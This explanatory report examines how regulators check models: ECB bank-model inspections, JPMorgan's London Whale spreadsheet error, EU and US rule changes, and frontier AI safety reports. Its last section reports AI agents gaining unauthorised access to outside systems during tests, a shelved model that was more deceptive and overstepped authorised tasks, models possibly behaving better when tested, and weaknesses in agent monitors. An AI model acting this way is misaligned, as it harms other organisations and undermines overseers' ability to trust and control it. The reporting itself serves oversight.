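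The ECB estimates that these limitations, together with model changes it approved during the review, raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the basic capital requirement of 8%, that is about €22 billion of extra capital. The median increase per investigation was 10%, but the average was 26%, so some increases must have been much larger.

According to the ECB's full report, supervisors imposed limitations when a model clearly understated risk, but also when its estimates were very uncertain or the bank managed its risks badly. In the latter two cases, a bank might have to hold more capital even if its estimate was right. The report therefore supports a weaker claim than the ECB's press release (2021), which said banks' capital ratios had fallen because the review "discovered that the banks held more risks than they previously estimated".

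Suppose a bank has 2,000 borrowers and 60 default in a year, but its records miss 20 of them, so it reports a default rate of 2% instead of 3%. If supervisors make it count all 60, its risk-weighted assets rise and its estimate becomes more accurate. A second bank correctly reports 3% but has only a few years of data, so supervisors make it add half a percentage point for safety. Its risk-weighted assets also rise, but if 3% of its borrowers default the following year, the new estimate is less accurate than the old one. The €275 billion includes increases like the first bank's and may include many like the second's.

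A limitation that raises every borrower's estimated risk by the same proportion also can't fix poor discrimination, because it leaves the ranking of borrowers unchanged. The bank has to rebuild the model to improve the ranking, perhaps with information about borrowers that it had left out.

The total is uncertain in other ways too. The ECB generally based its estimates on each bank's loans at the start of the investigation, and limitations end once the bank has fixed the problems. Some of the increase came from model changes that banks had themselves submitted for approval. Some banks improved their models before the inspectors arrived, withdrew changes they realised would fail, or gave up a model and went back to a simpler method. The €275 billion leaves out these responses, which may have been among the most useful effects of the review.

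Some of the increase very probably corrected real errors. German banks' approved models had understated defaults between 2008 and 2012, and 14 of the 65 banks in the review were German. To separate correction from caution, researchers would need to compare each model's predictions with actual defaults for several years before and after its repair. The ECB's report came too early to make this comparison for many models. The years around its publication would also be a poor test, because government support during the COVID-19 pandemic kept some companies from defaulting.

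### JPMorgan's "London Whale" loss

The ECB's review covers many models but gives little detail about how any one of them went wrong. A task force of JPMorgan Chase managers and a US Senate subcommittee both investigated a 2012 loss at the bank, and the long reports they published in 2013 are much more detailed.

The loss came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, whose London traders held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One trader's positions were so large that others in the market called him the London Whale. In January 2012 the office's value-at-risk, an estimate of the level its daily losses should rarely exceed, rose above its $95 million limit. The bank responded by bringing in a new model, already in development, that gave a lower figure, instead of having the traders reduce their positions.

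According to the task force, the model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before and reported to a trader. On 23 January the trader e-mailed the developer, telling him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", according to the task force's account, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*. The task force found some evidence that this pressure led the bank's Model Review Group, which had to approve the model, to speed up its work.

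The group approved the model on 30 January, about ten months after US regulators had issued SR 11-7. The group had compared the model's predictions with actual results for only some of the trading days in a two-month period. The test was too short to reveal much. Even a model that had exceptions three times as often as it should would have about a 30% chance of having none in 40 trading days.

The reviewers did notice one serious weakness. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. They approved the model anyway, along with a plan for the office to automate the process. The task force found that nobody checked whether the office had done so.

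The spreadsheets also contained a formula error. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which is twice the average. This halved every movement the formula calculated and made the market look less volatile than it was. For example, if a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave a movement of about 4.8% instead of about 9.5%.

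When the new model came into use, the office's reported value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, well below the limit. The task force could not tell how much the formula error had contributed to the fall, when it had entered the spreadsheets or whether it affected every product. The new model would probably have given a lower figure than the old one even without the error.

The bank changed the way it measured risk but kept the same value-at-risk limit. The *Consent Order* (2013) from the OCC, the national bank regulator, found that this let the office keep adding risk without exceeding the limit, and required the bank to make corrections. The face value of the office's credit derivatives grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March 2012. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected its average value-at-risk for the first quarter from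 $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually passed $6 billion.

Most of the steps that SR 11-7 asked for existed in some form:

| Expected step | What the bank had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Review by independent staff | A Model Review Group separate from the traders | A trader pressed for approval, and the group may have hurried |
| A comparison with actual results | A backtest | It covered too few days to reveal much |
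| Checks that the model calculates correctly | A review of the spreadsheets | Reviewers saw the manual copying but missed the wrong formula |
| Repair of known weaknesses | A written plan to automate the process | Nobody checked that the work had been done |
| Controls on how the model is used | A limit on value-at-risk | The bank didn't reconsider the limit when the model changed |

This looks like the decoupling described earlier, but the reviewers did identify the manual spreadsheets as a risk. If the bank had automated them before using the model, someone might have found the formula while rebuilding the calculation.

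A better model might not have prevented the loss. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels in the first four months of 2012, and managers who overlooked those might also have overlooked a warning from a better model. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the bank blamed poor judgement, execution and escalation, and said that scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

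SR 11-7 was also still new, so the bank may not have finished implementing it. A case that became famous because it ended in disaster can't show how often such reviews work, since traders and reviewers at other banks may have stopped bad models without outsiders hearing about it.

The OCC treated the guidance as part of the solution. Its order required JPMorgan to follow SR 11-7, which until then had been only guidance, and to use templates so that developers would document every important aspect of a model before review. Beyond documentation, the bank had to employ enough qualified developers, stop its reviewers from relying too heavily on what developers told them, and give reviewers explicit authority to challenge developers. If the bank used a model before review, it might have to hold extra capital until it had validated the model. JPMorgan agreed to the order without admitting or denying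 the OCC's findings.

The bank's own remedies were similar. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a notice to investors, reports that a board committee recommended more regular reports to directors about model approvals and clearer expectations about the independence and standing of risk staff. The second recommendation addresses the problem more directly, because a reviewer whom a trader can hurry needs more authority, which a longer validation report would not provide.

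### What inspection adds to a file

The wrong formula in JPMorgan's model would have been hard to find by reading documentation, which could have described the calculation the developer intended, dividing each change by an average. To discover that the spreadsheet did something else, a reviewer would have had to open it or recalculate some of its results. Similarly, if a bank leaves defaults out of its records, its file may still describe the calculation perfectly, and only someone who can see the loan data will notice the omission. For this reason, all the ECB's credit investigations included a review of the bank's data.

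Access is of little use to inspectors who don't know what to look for. The ECB gave its teams a common set of methods and tests, and specialists compared the findings across banks. These comparisons can reveal problems that inspectors couldn't see in any single file. For example, one bank's assumption about future losses may sound reasonable until a supervisor sees that similar banks with similar loans have assumed much higher losses. Comparison can also mislead, because the unusual bank is sometimes right.

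Inspectors also need the power to restrict a model's use. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model on the understanding that the office would repair it later, and the office lost nothing by not doing so. A bank under an ECB limitation often has to hold extra capital until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has repaired the model, so delay is expensive. Bank managers could create a similar incentive by letting reviewers cap the amount that traders may risk with an unfinished model.

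Inspectors may not use any of these advantages. The OCC had examiners based at JPMorgan. Senate investigators found that the bank had told the OCC about its breached limits and about a new model that would greatly reduce its reported risk, but the OCC did not follow up at the time. The examiners could have investigated the model but only received reports about it, much like the meat inspectors described earlier.

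Inspection is also slow. The ECB's review covered only a selection of credit models, yet it lasted more than four years and was the largest project its supervisors had ever undertaken. Supervisors cannot inspect every model often, and documents help them choose which ones to inspect. The ECB chose models partly from the results of banks' own validation and audit work, and it plans to keep using validation reports to decide which models need a closer look. But weak validation was one of the most common problems its inspectors found, so a favorable report may mean only that a bank's validators missed the same fault as its developers.

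## What happened when mandates were tightened or withdrawn

When a mandate begins or ends on a known date and applies to some developers but not others, researchers can compare the two groups before and after the change. Such a natural experiment can help show how models would have turned out under different rules, whereas an inspection shows only how they turned out under one set. Europe tightened its rules for medical devices in 2021 and later postponed parts of the AI Act. US regulators loosened their rules for health software and bank models in 2026. So far, these changes have produced much more evidence about regulators' reasons than about model quality.

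### The European Medical Device Regulation

The EU wrote its Medical Device Regulation partly in response to a scandal over breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it had declared, and the notified body that audited its quality system did not notice. The regulation therefore made unannounced visits to manufacturers compulsory and raised the standard of clinical evidence, as well as requiring longer files.

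Under the previous law, many manufacturers could put their diagnostic software in the lowest risk class and declare for themselves that it met the requirements. The biggest change for this software was that the new regulation moved most of it into classes that require checks by a notified body.

Notified bodies struggled with the extra work. The European Commission reported in January 2023 that these bodies had received 8,120 applications under the regulation by October 2022, for devices of all kinds, and had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk.

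These figures show a queue, but not whether the devices that got through it were better. A count of withdrawn products would also be hard to interpret. A company might withdraw software because it could not show that the software worked, which would benefit patients, or because a good product had too few customers to justify the cost of a certificate, which would harm them.

The number of safety reports could rise even if devices became safer, because the regulation shortened the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 30 days to 15 and increased monitoring after sale. The first parts of EUDAMED, the EU's device database, became compulsory for manufacturers only in May 2026. Without a complete list of the devices on sale, researchers cannot calculate what share of them caused harm before and after 2021. The best available comparison is still the growth in published papers about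 radiology software, though that growth has other likely causes.

The Commission proposed loosening the regulation in December 2025. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept that proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Many older devices have until 2028 to comply, so the EU may rewrite the regulation before it fully applies to them.

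### The AI Act's postponed duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring, and a year later for AI in products that already had their own safety laws. In 2026 the EU postponed both dates through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, gives the new timetable:

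| Type of system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring of individuals | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One stated reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act sets broad requirements, and a company that follows an official EU standard can presume it meets the requirements that standard covers. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to write these standards in 2023, but the organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still in development.

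Without a standard, a company can still write a long technical file, but it has no agreed way to decide whether its tests are good enough. Postponing the duties until standards exist could therefore lead to better testing. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mainly bought time, with changes "more cosmetic than real".

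The future treatment of medical devices is less settled than the table suggests. The amendment was also meant to remove double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*). Device manufacturers want to go further, and industry groups have asked the EU to put the AI Act's requirements into medical device law so that companies follow a single set of rules (Consejo General de Colegios Farmacéuticos, *La industria sanitaria europea reclama una regulación única para la inteligencia artificial*).

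TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warns that the reform of medical device law could remove medical devices from the AI Act altogether. TÜV-Verband represents German testing and certification companies, which have a commercial interest in keeping assessments compulsory. Neither supporters nor opponents of the removal have results to cite, because the Act's high-risk duties have not yet applied to any medical device.

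### Model cards for US health software

The US health department (HHS) introduced a documentation mandate for predictive tools in health-record software and withdrew it within two years. The mandate was part of a certification programme that is voluntary for developers but hard to avoid, since nearly all general hospitals outside the federal system use certified software.

From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these "source attributes" included who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a poor model.

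HHS proposed removing both requirements in December 2025 and published its final decision on 28 October 2026. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the new rule by GAO, the congressional watchdog.

#### The department's reasons

In its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), HHS wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local patients.

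This does not show that nobody used the information. Hospitals had no duty to publish what their staff read or which products they rejected. But HHS could have asked developers for usage figures, as it had for other features. The same proposal cites developers' test reports on a feature that helps clinicians combine medical records from different sources, and notes that Epic's customers had used the feature to reconcile 66 million medications.

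HHS also cited developers' reports that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use source attributes. Its source was an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to comply, sent less than four months after the requirement began. The claim is plausible, since a doctor treating a patient is unlikely to read about training data, but a hospital would be more likely to use it when deciding whether to buy or switch on a tool.

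When HHS adopted the mandate, it forecast savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from better sepsis detection alone. It assumed that hospitals would choose more accurate models if they had better information about them. By December 2025, HHS understood that the benefits were not appearing, and called its belief that hospitals would value the information "incorrect". Less than one year is a short time to test a ten-year forecast, particularly as hospitals rarely replace their record systems. However, HHS never showed that model cards had produced any of the predicted savings.

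Other reasons had little to do with whether the mandate worked. Developers objected that technology companies outside the certification programme could sell similar tools without meeting the same requirements. President Trump had also revoked two executive orders that HHS cited when it adopted the mandate, and had ordered agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. HHS acknowledged that it first proposed the mandate more than six months before the main AI order that Trump revoked.

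According to Nonalgorithmic, the department argued in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. But many of the tools fall outside FDA's device review.

#### The objections

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made the most detailed objection. His letter to HHS (California Department of Justice, 2026) drew on an inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms that his department had begun in 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and that they generally could not see how the vendors had built them. Some hospitals had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

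The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. The coalition has since tried out its own model cards in 36 health systems.

This is good evidence that hospitals want more information, but not that the federal model cards improved their decisions. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the cards. The survey respondents belonged to a group that promotes responsible AI, and they reported what they considered important, not what they had read or changed. The letter describes no hospital that rejected, repaired or retested a model because of a source attribute.

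Bonta's stronger argument was that if hospitals found the cards hard to use, or developers filled them with vague or misleading statements, HHS could have improved the cards instead of abolishing them. He also pointed out that hospitals must still make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age. Their software suppliers will no longer have to give them the information that would help them do this.

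Other groups raised practical concerns. The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) had supported the original rule, partly because it made algorithms more transparent, and noted that rural hospitals had spent heavily to comply with it. WEDI, which works on health data exchange, had heard from physicians that decision support was valuable. Those physicians may have liked only the alerts, since a physician can find a sepsis warning useful without reading its model card.

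HHS responded to criticism of other parts of its plan. It had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria but removed 14, revised seven and kept 39 (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes the final version as significantly scaled back. HHS still removed the model cards, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes in the final rule but did not mention model cards.

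#### How much time will developers save?

When HHS announced the proposal, it estimated that developers would save more than 1.4 million hours of compliance work in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average (ASTP/ONC, *HHS Proposes HTI-5 Rule to Streamline Certification Program*). The estimate covers all the proposed changes, from model cards to security features and reports to public health agencies, so it does not show how many hours developers spent on model cards. HHS also assumed that it would remove 34 criteria.

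The financial estimates are just as hard to break down. Pennic gives the final rule's expected savings as $1.55 billion. This is the present value of about $108 million a year in perpetuity, discounted at 7% a year, so developers will not save that sum soon. HHS had estimated $1.53 billion for the much broader proposal, so the total rose slightly even though HHS dropped more than half of the planned removals. Perhaps most of the savings came from the parts that survived, or HHS changed its method. Either way, the total does not measure the cost of documenting AI.

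### US bank supervision in 2026

SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, cut back the guidance on documentation. Under SR 11-7, documentation was meant to be clear enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to follow. The new guidance covers the subject in two sentences, in which the Federal Reserve and the other two bank regulators say that "adequate" documentation supports good risk management, for example by helping a bank track recommendations and repairs.

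The regulators kept more of what SR 11-7 had said about testing. They still describe independent challenge, comparison of predictions with outcomes, and continued monitoring as sound practice, and they still expect validators to document a model's design and main assumptions. But they no longer suggest that banks review every model at least once a year. The timing now depends on the model and its use.

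SR 26-2 states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This is a smaller change than it seems, because under 2021 regulations cited in a footnote, examiners were already not supposed to criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance. The footnote adds that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. An examiner therefore could not object merely because a validation report lacks a section, but could object if the missing analysis had exposed the bank to serious losses.

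The new guidance also applies to fewer banks and models. Regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, including a typical credit-scoring model. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence. Regulators excluded these systems because the technology is new and changing quickly, and they left each bank to decide what controls such systems need.

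The regulators say the revision reflects 15 years of supervisory experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. They do not say how often SR 11-7 led banks to fix a model, or how much it cost them. SR 26-2 therefore does not show whether documentation failed to improve models or improved them but cost too much.

In August 2026 regulators also limited examiners' criticism of banks' processes and documentation. Supporters want examiners to concentrate on risks that could seriously damage a bank's finances. Opponents reply that weak processes often precede losses. At JPMorgan, reviewers knew months before the losses became public that staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, which was formally only a process flaw.

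Both sides can cite the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk in 2022. Managers responded by changing the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, rather than by reducing the risk. An examiner who questioned that change would have been criticising a modelling process before it had caused a loss. But the bank also had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, so supporters of the new limits can argue that examiners had raised plenty of concerns without forcing the bank to deal with the most dangerous one.

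In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Like the August limits, it is too recent to have measurably affected how well banks' models predict.

### Why repeal does not prove failure

The withdrawal of a mandate is weak evidence about whether it was useful, since a regulator may withdraw one because it did not work, because it cost too much or because a new government wants fewer rules. HHS's proposal used both high and low use as reasons to remove requirements, and each argument is reasonable on its own. The department proposed dropping the requirement for combining medical records partly because so many clinicians used the feature that developers would keep it anyway. It proposed dropping a requirement for privacy labels partly because so few products had them.

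The same caution applies when regulators introduce a mandate. HHS relied on a forecast when it adopted model cards and on a lack of public evidence when it removed them. It did not measure at either point whether predictive tools in hospitals had become more accurate.

The recent changes could still provide better evidence if researchers collect the right data:

| Rule change | Models affected | Possible comparison | What to measure | Main difficulty |
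|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Software that previously did not need a notified body | Software that already needed one | Accuracy on the same images | Many older products have until 2028 to comply |
| AI Act | Credit scores for individuals | The same lenders' models for companies | Predicted and actual defaults | A recession may affect the two groups differently |
| End of model cards | Predictive tools in certified software | Similar tools from companies outside the programme | Discrimination and calibration at the same hospitals | Developers may have cut back before the repeal |
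| SR 26-2 | Models at banks just below $30 billion | Models at banks just above it | Expected and actual loan losses | Regulators relaxed their expectations for both groups |

Suppose that, before SR 26-2, banks on both sides of the $30 billion line underestimated their loan losses by 10%. Three years later, the smaller banks underestimate them by 18% and the larger ones by 15%. The smaller banks' error grew by 8 percentage points, but the larger banks' error also grew by 5, perhaps because the economy weakened. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, only the remaining 3 points are due to the line. A before-and-after comparison of the smaller banks alone would attribute all 8 to the new guidance. These numbers are invented, and a real study would be harder because few US banks are close to $30 billion in size.

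Even those 3 points would not measure the full effect of SR 26-2. Banks above the line also got a shorter passage on documentation and the same assurance about supervisory criticism, so the comparison would miss any effect that the two groups shared. It would also miss slow effects, because a bank that stops updating its documents this year can still rely on its existing files and experienced staff, and may not have trouble until those people leave.

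Some of the most useful records on health software may soon disappear. Before the requirement ends on 28 December, developers could save logs of how often users opened the source attributes. Hospitals could record which tools they rejected or retested after reading those attributes. Researchers could then check the department's claim that the information went unused, and separately examine its use by purchasing and safety staff, whom Nonalgorithmic describes as its real readers.

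The repeal will also divide hospitals into those that ask for the same information in their contracts and those that don't. Comparing them would show whether hospitals that demand documents end up with more accurate tools, but not whether the documents are the reason, because hospitals with strong AI teams are more likely both to demand them and to test the tools themselves. Researchers could reduce this problem by comparing hospitals whose contracts come up for renewal just before and just after the repeal, because the timing of a renewal should have little to do with the quality of a hospital's AI team.

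Records of corrected decisions would be more informative than logs or contracts. One example comes from Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Nonalgorithmic, citing records from the trial in Texas, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. A hospital that kept similar records for its sepsis alerts could see whether the alerts became less reliable after the model cards disappeared.

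## Frontier AI safety reports and the lessons that carry over

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, often called frontier models, now publish or file reports on their models' dangers, tests and safeguards. The company responsible for the model writes the report, as with FDA submissions and bank validation files. But frontier reports mostly concern harms that no regulator has recorded, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

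### What the reports contain

When developers release a model, they usually publish a long document about it called a system card. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes periodic reports on the risks from all its models together, including some it has not released. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers the models the company had by 15 July.

Much of it concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues from eight claims that the risk of a catastrophe is low. It claims, for example, that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities from testers, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes and behaving better during them.

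According to a blog post on ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that it had not noticed earlier. A 510(k) summary for a medical device does not have to include such frank disclosures.

### What the law requires

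California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

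An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports will be exempt from the state's public records law. A similar law takes effect in Illinois in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

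The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, while its duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories with the most capable models must send the European Commission a report on each one before putting it on the market. They must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

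| Rule | In force | Published | Sent to officials | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework; report with each new model | Incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of internal risks | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | January 2027 | Framework; report on each model | Incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Summaries where needed to limit risk | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

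The American regulators are only starting to hire. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Both states' laws apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could fall outside them.

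Congress has not overridden the state laws, and White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that it seems unable to agree on federal rules. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Several draft federal bills would override at least part of the state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought one of these, a leaked draft from Anthropic, was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

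Legal duties may already have produced a second set of documents. Besides its main safety policy, Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticises it as a weaker alternative that has no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needs the flexibility. If staff follow the stronger policy, the second document does little harm, but a regulator who can enforce only the weaker one can require less of the company.

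### What outside readers found

The most detailed outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and does not accept payment from the companies. It has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising the evidence.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic was expected to correct the public version, which would improve the document but not necessarily the model.

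In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reached a similar verdict on the August report. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

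If a frontier model is safe because it can't do much damage, the next model may not be safe. Similarly, a bank's default model can look accurate in a boom because few borrowers default, and then fail in a recession.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November about the August report, again agrees that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" how much research was accelerating.

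Outside readers have similar complaints. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz values the August report's disclosures but objects that Anthropic conceded several criticisms without changing its conclusions.

These reviews are limited evidence about the industry, because Anthropic invited METR in and most of its competitors have not had their reports examined so closely. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers more companies, scoring 13 developers on 100 items of information. The average was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. The researchers had changed the items and added companies, so developers had not necessarily become more secretive. The scores also predate SB 53 and measure how much companies disclose, not whether their models are safe.

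### A model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

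Testing clearly changed an expensive decision here, but it is much harder to credit a reporting duty with the change. OpenAI said the model had failed the company's own standards. SB 53 was in force, but it sets no standard that a model must pass.

The law could still have had an indirect effect. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments, and false statements about catastrophic risk can bring a fine. That gives a company with embarrassing results a reason to wait. But OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to delay. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), one of its AI agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, and in August OpenAI said it would slow development while it overhauled its systems. Outsiders can't separate these motives without internal records of who argued for the delay and why.

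The case also shows a gap in SB 53. A company has to publish a model report only when it releases the model, so it can shelve a model without publishing anything about it. Researchers therefore get more information about models that passed their tests than about models that failed, although they would probably learn more from the failures.

### Require tests, not only descriptions

The best support for this lesson comes from California's workplace inspections, where injuries fell only when inspectors enforced more than the written plan. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern. A legislature that applied the lesson would require particular tests, or at least their results, instead of letting each company describe whatever tests it chose.

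Researchers can test a medical model against known answers, for example by finding out later which patients had cancer and counting how many cancers the software missed. Nobody has a comparable set of cases in which a frontier model did or did not cause a catastrophe. Testers have to use substitutes, such as whether a model can complete a long piece of research without help, and then argue about what success would mean.

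The substitutes also become less informative as models improve. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes successfully half the time. For an early version of Claude Mythos, METR could estimate only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Later models have made the problem worse, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

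A law that named today's tests could therefore soon require companies to run tests that every new model passes. A fixed set of tests also can't cover everything people do with a frontier model, which may be used to write software or advise a chemist. Even for mammography software, which has a single use, tests failed to predict how it would work in clinics.

A weaker form of the lesson still applies. Regulators could require companies to test for particular dangers, and let evaluators choose the tests and replace them as they become less useful. Regulators could also ask for the raw results, which would let a reviewer notice when a test has become too easy.

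### Give reviewers access and power

In banking, inspectors who could examine the data found faults in models that supervisors had already approved. The evidence from frontier AI suggests a similar pattern.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

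METR did not find the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic's staff looked again because someone outside was going to see the records, which is how effective challenge is supposed to work. During the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training could make models' reasoning harder to monitor. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this.

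Reviewers' access to information varies widely. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. The October review of the misalignment section used only Anthropic's internal report. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

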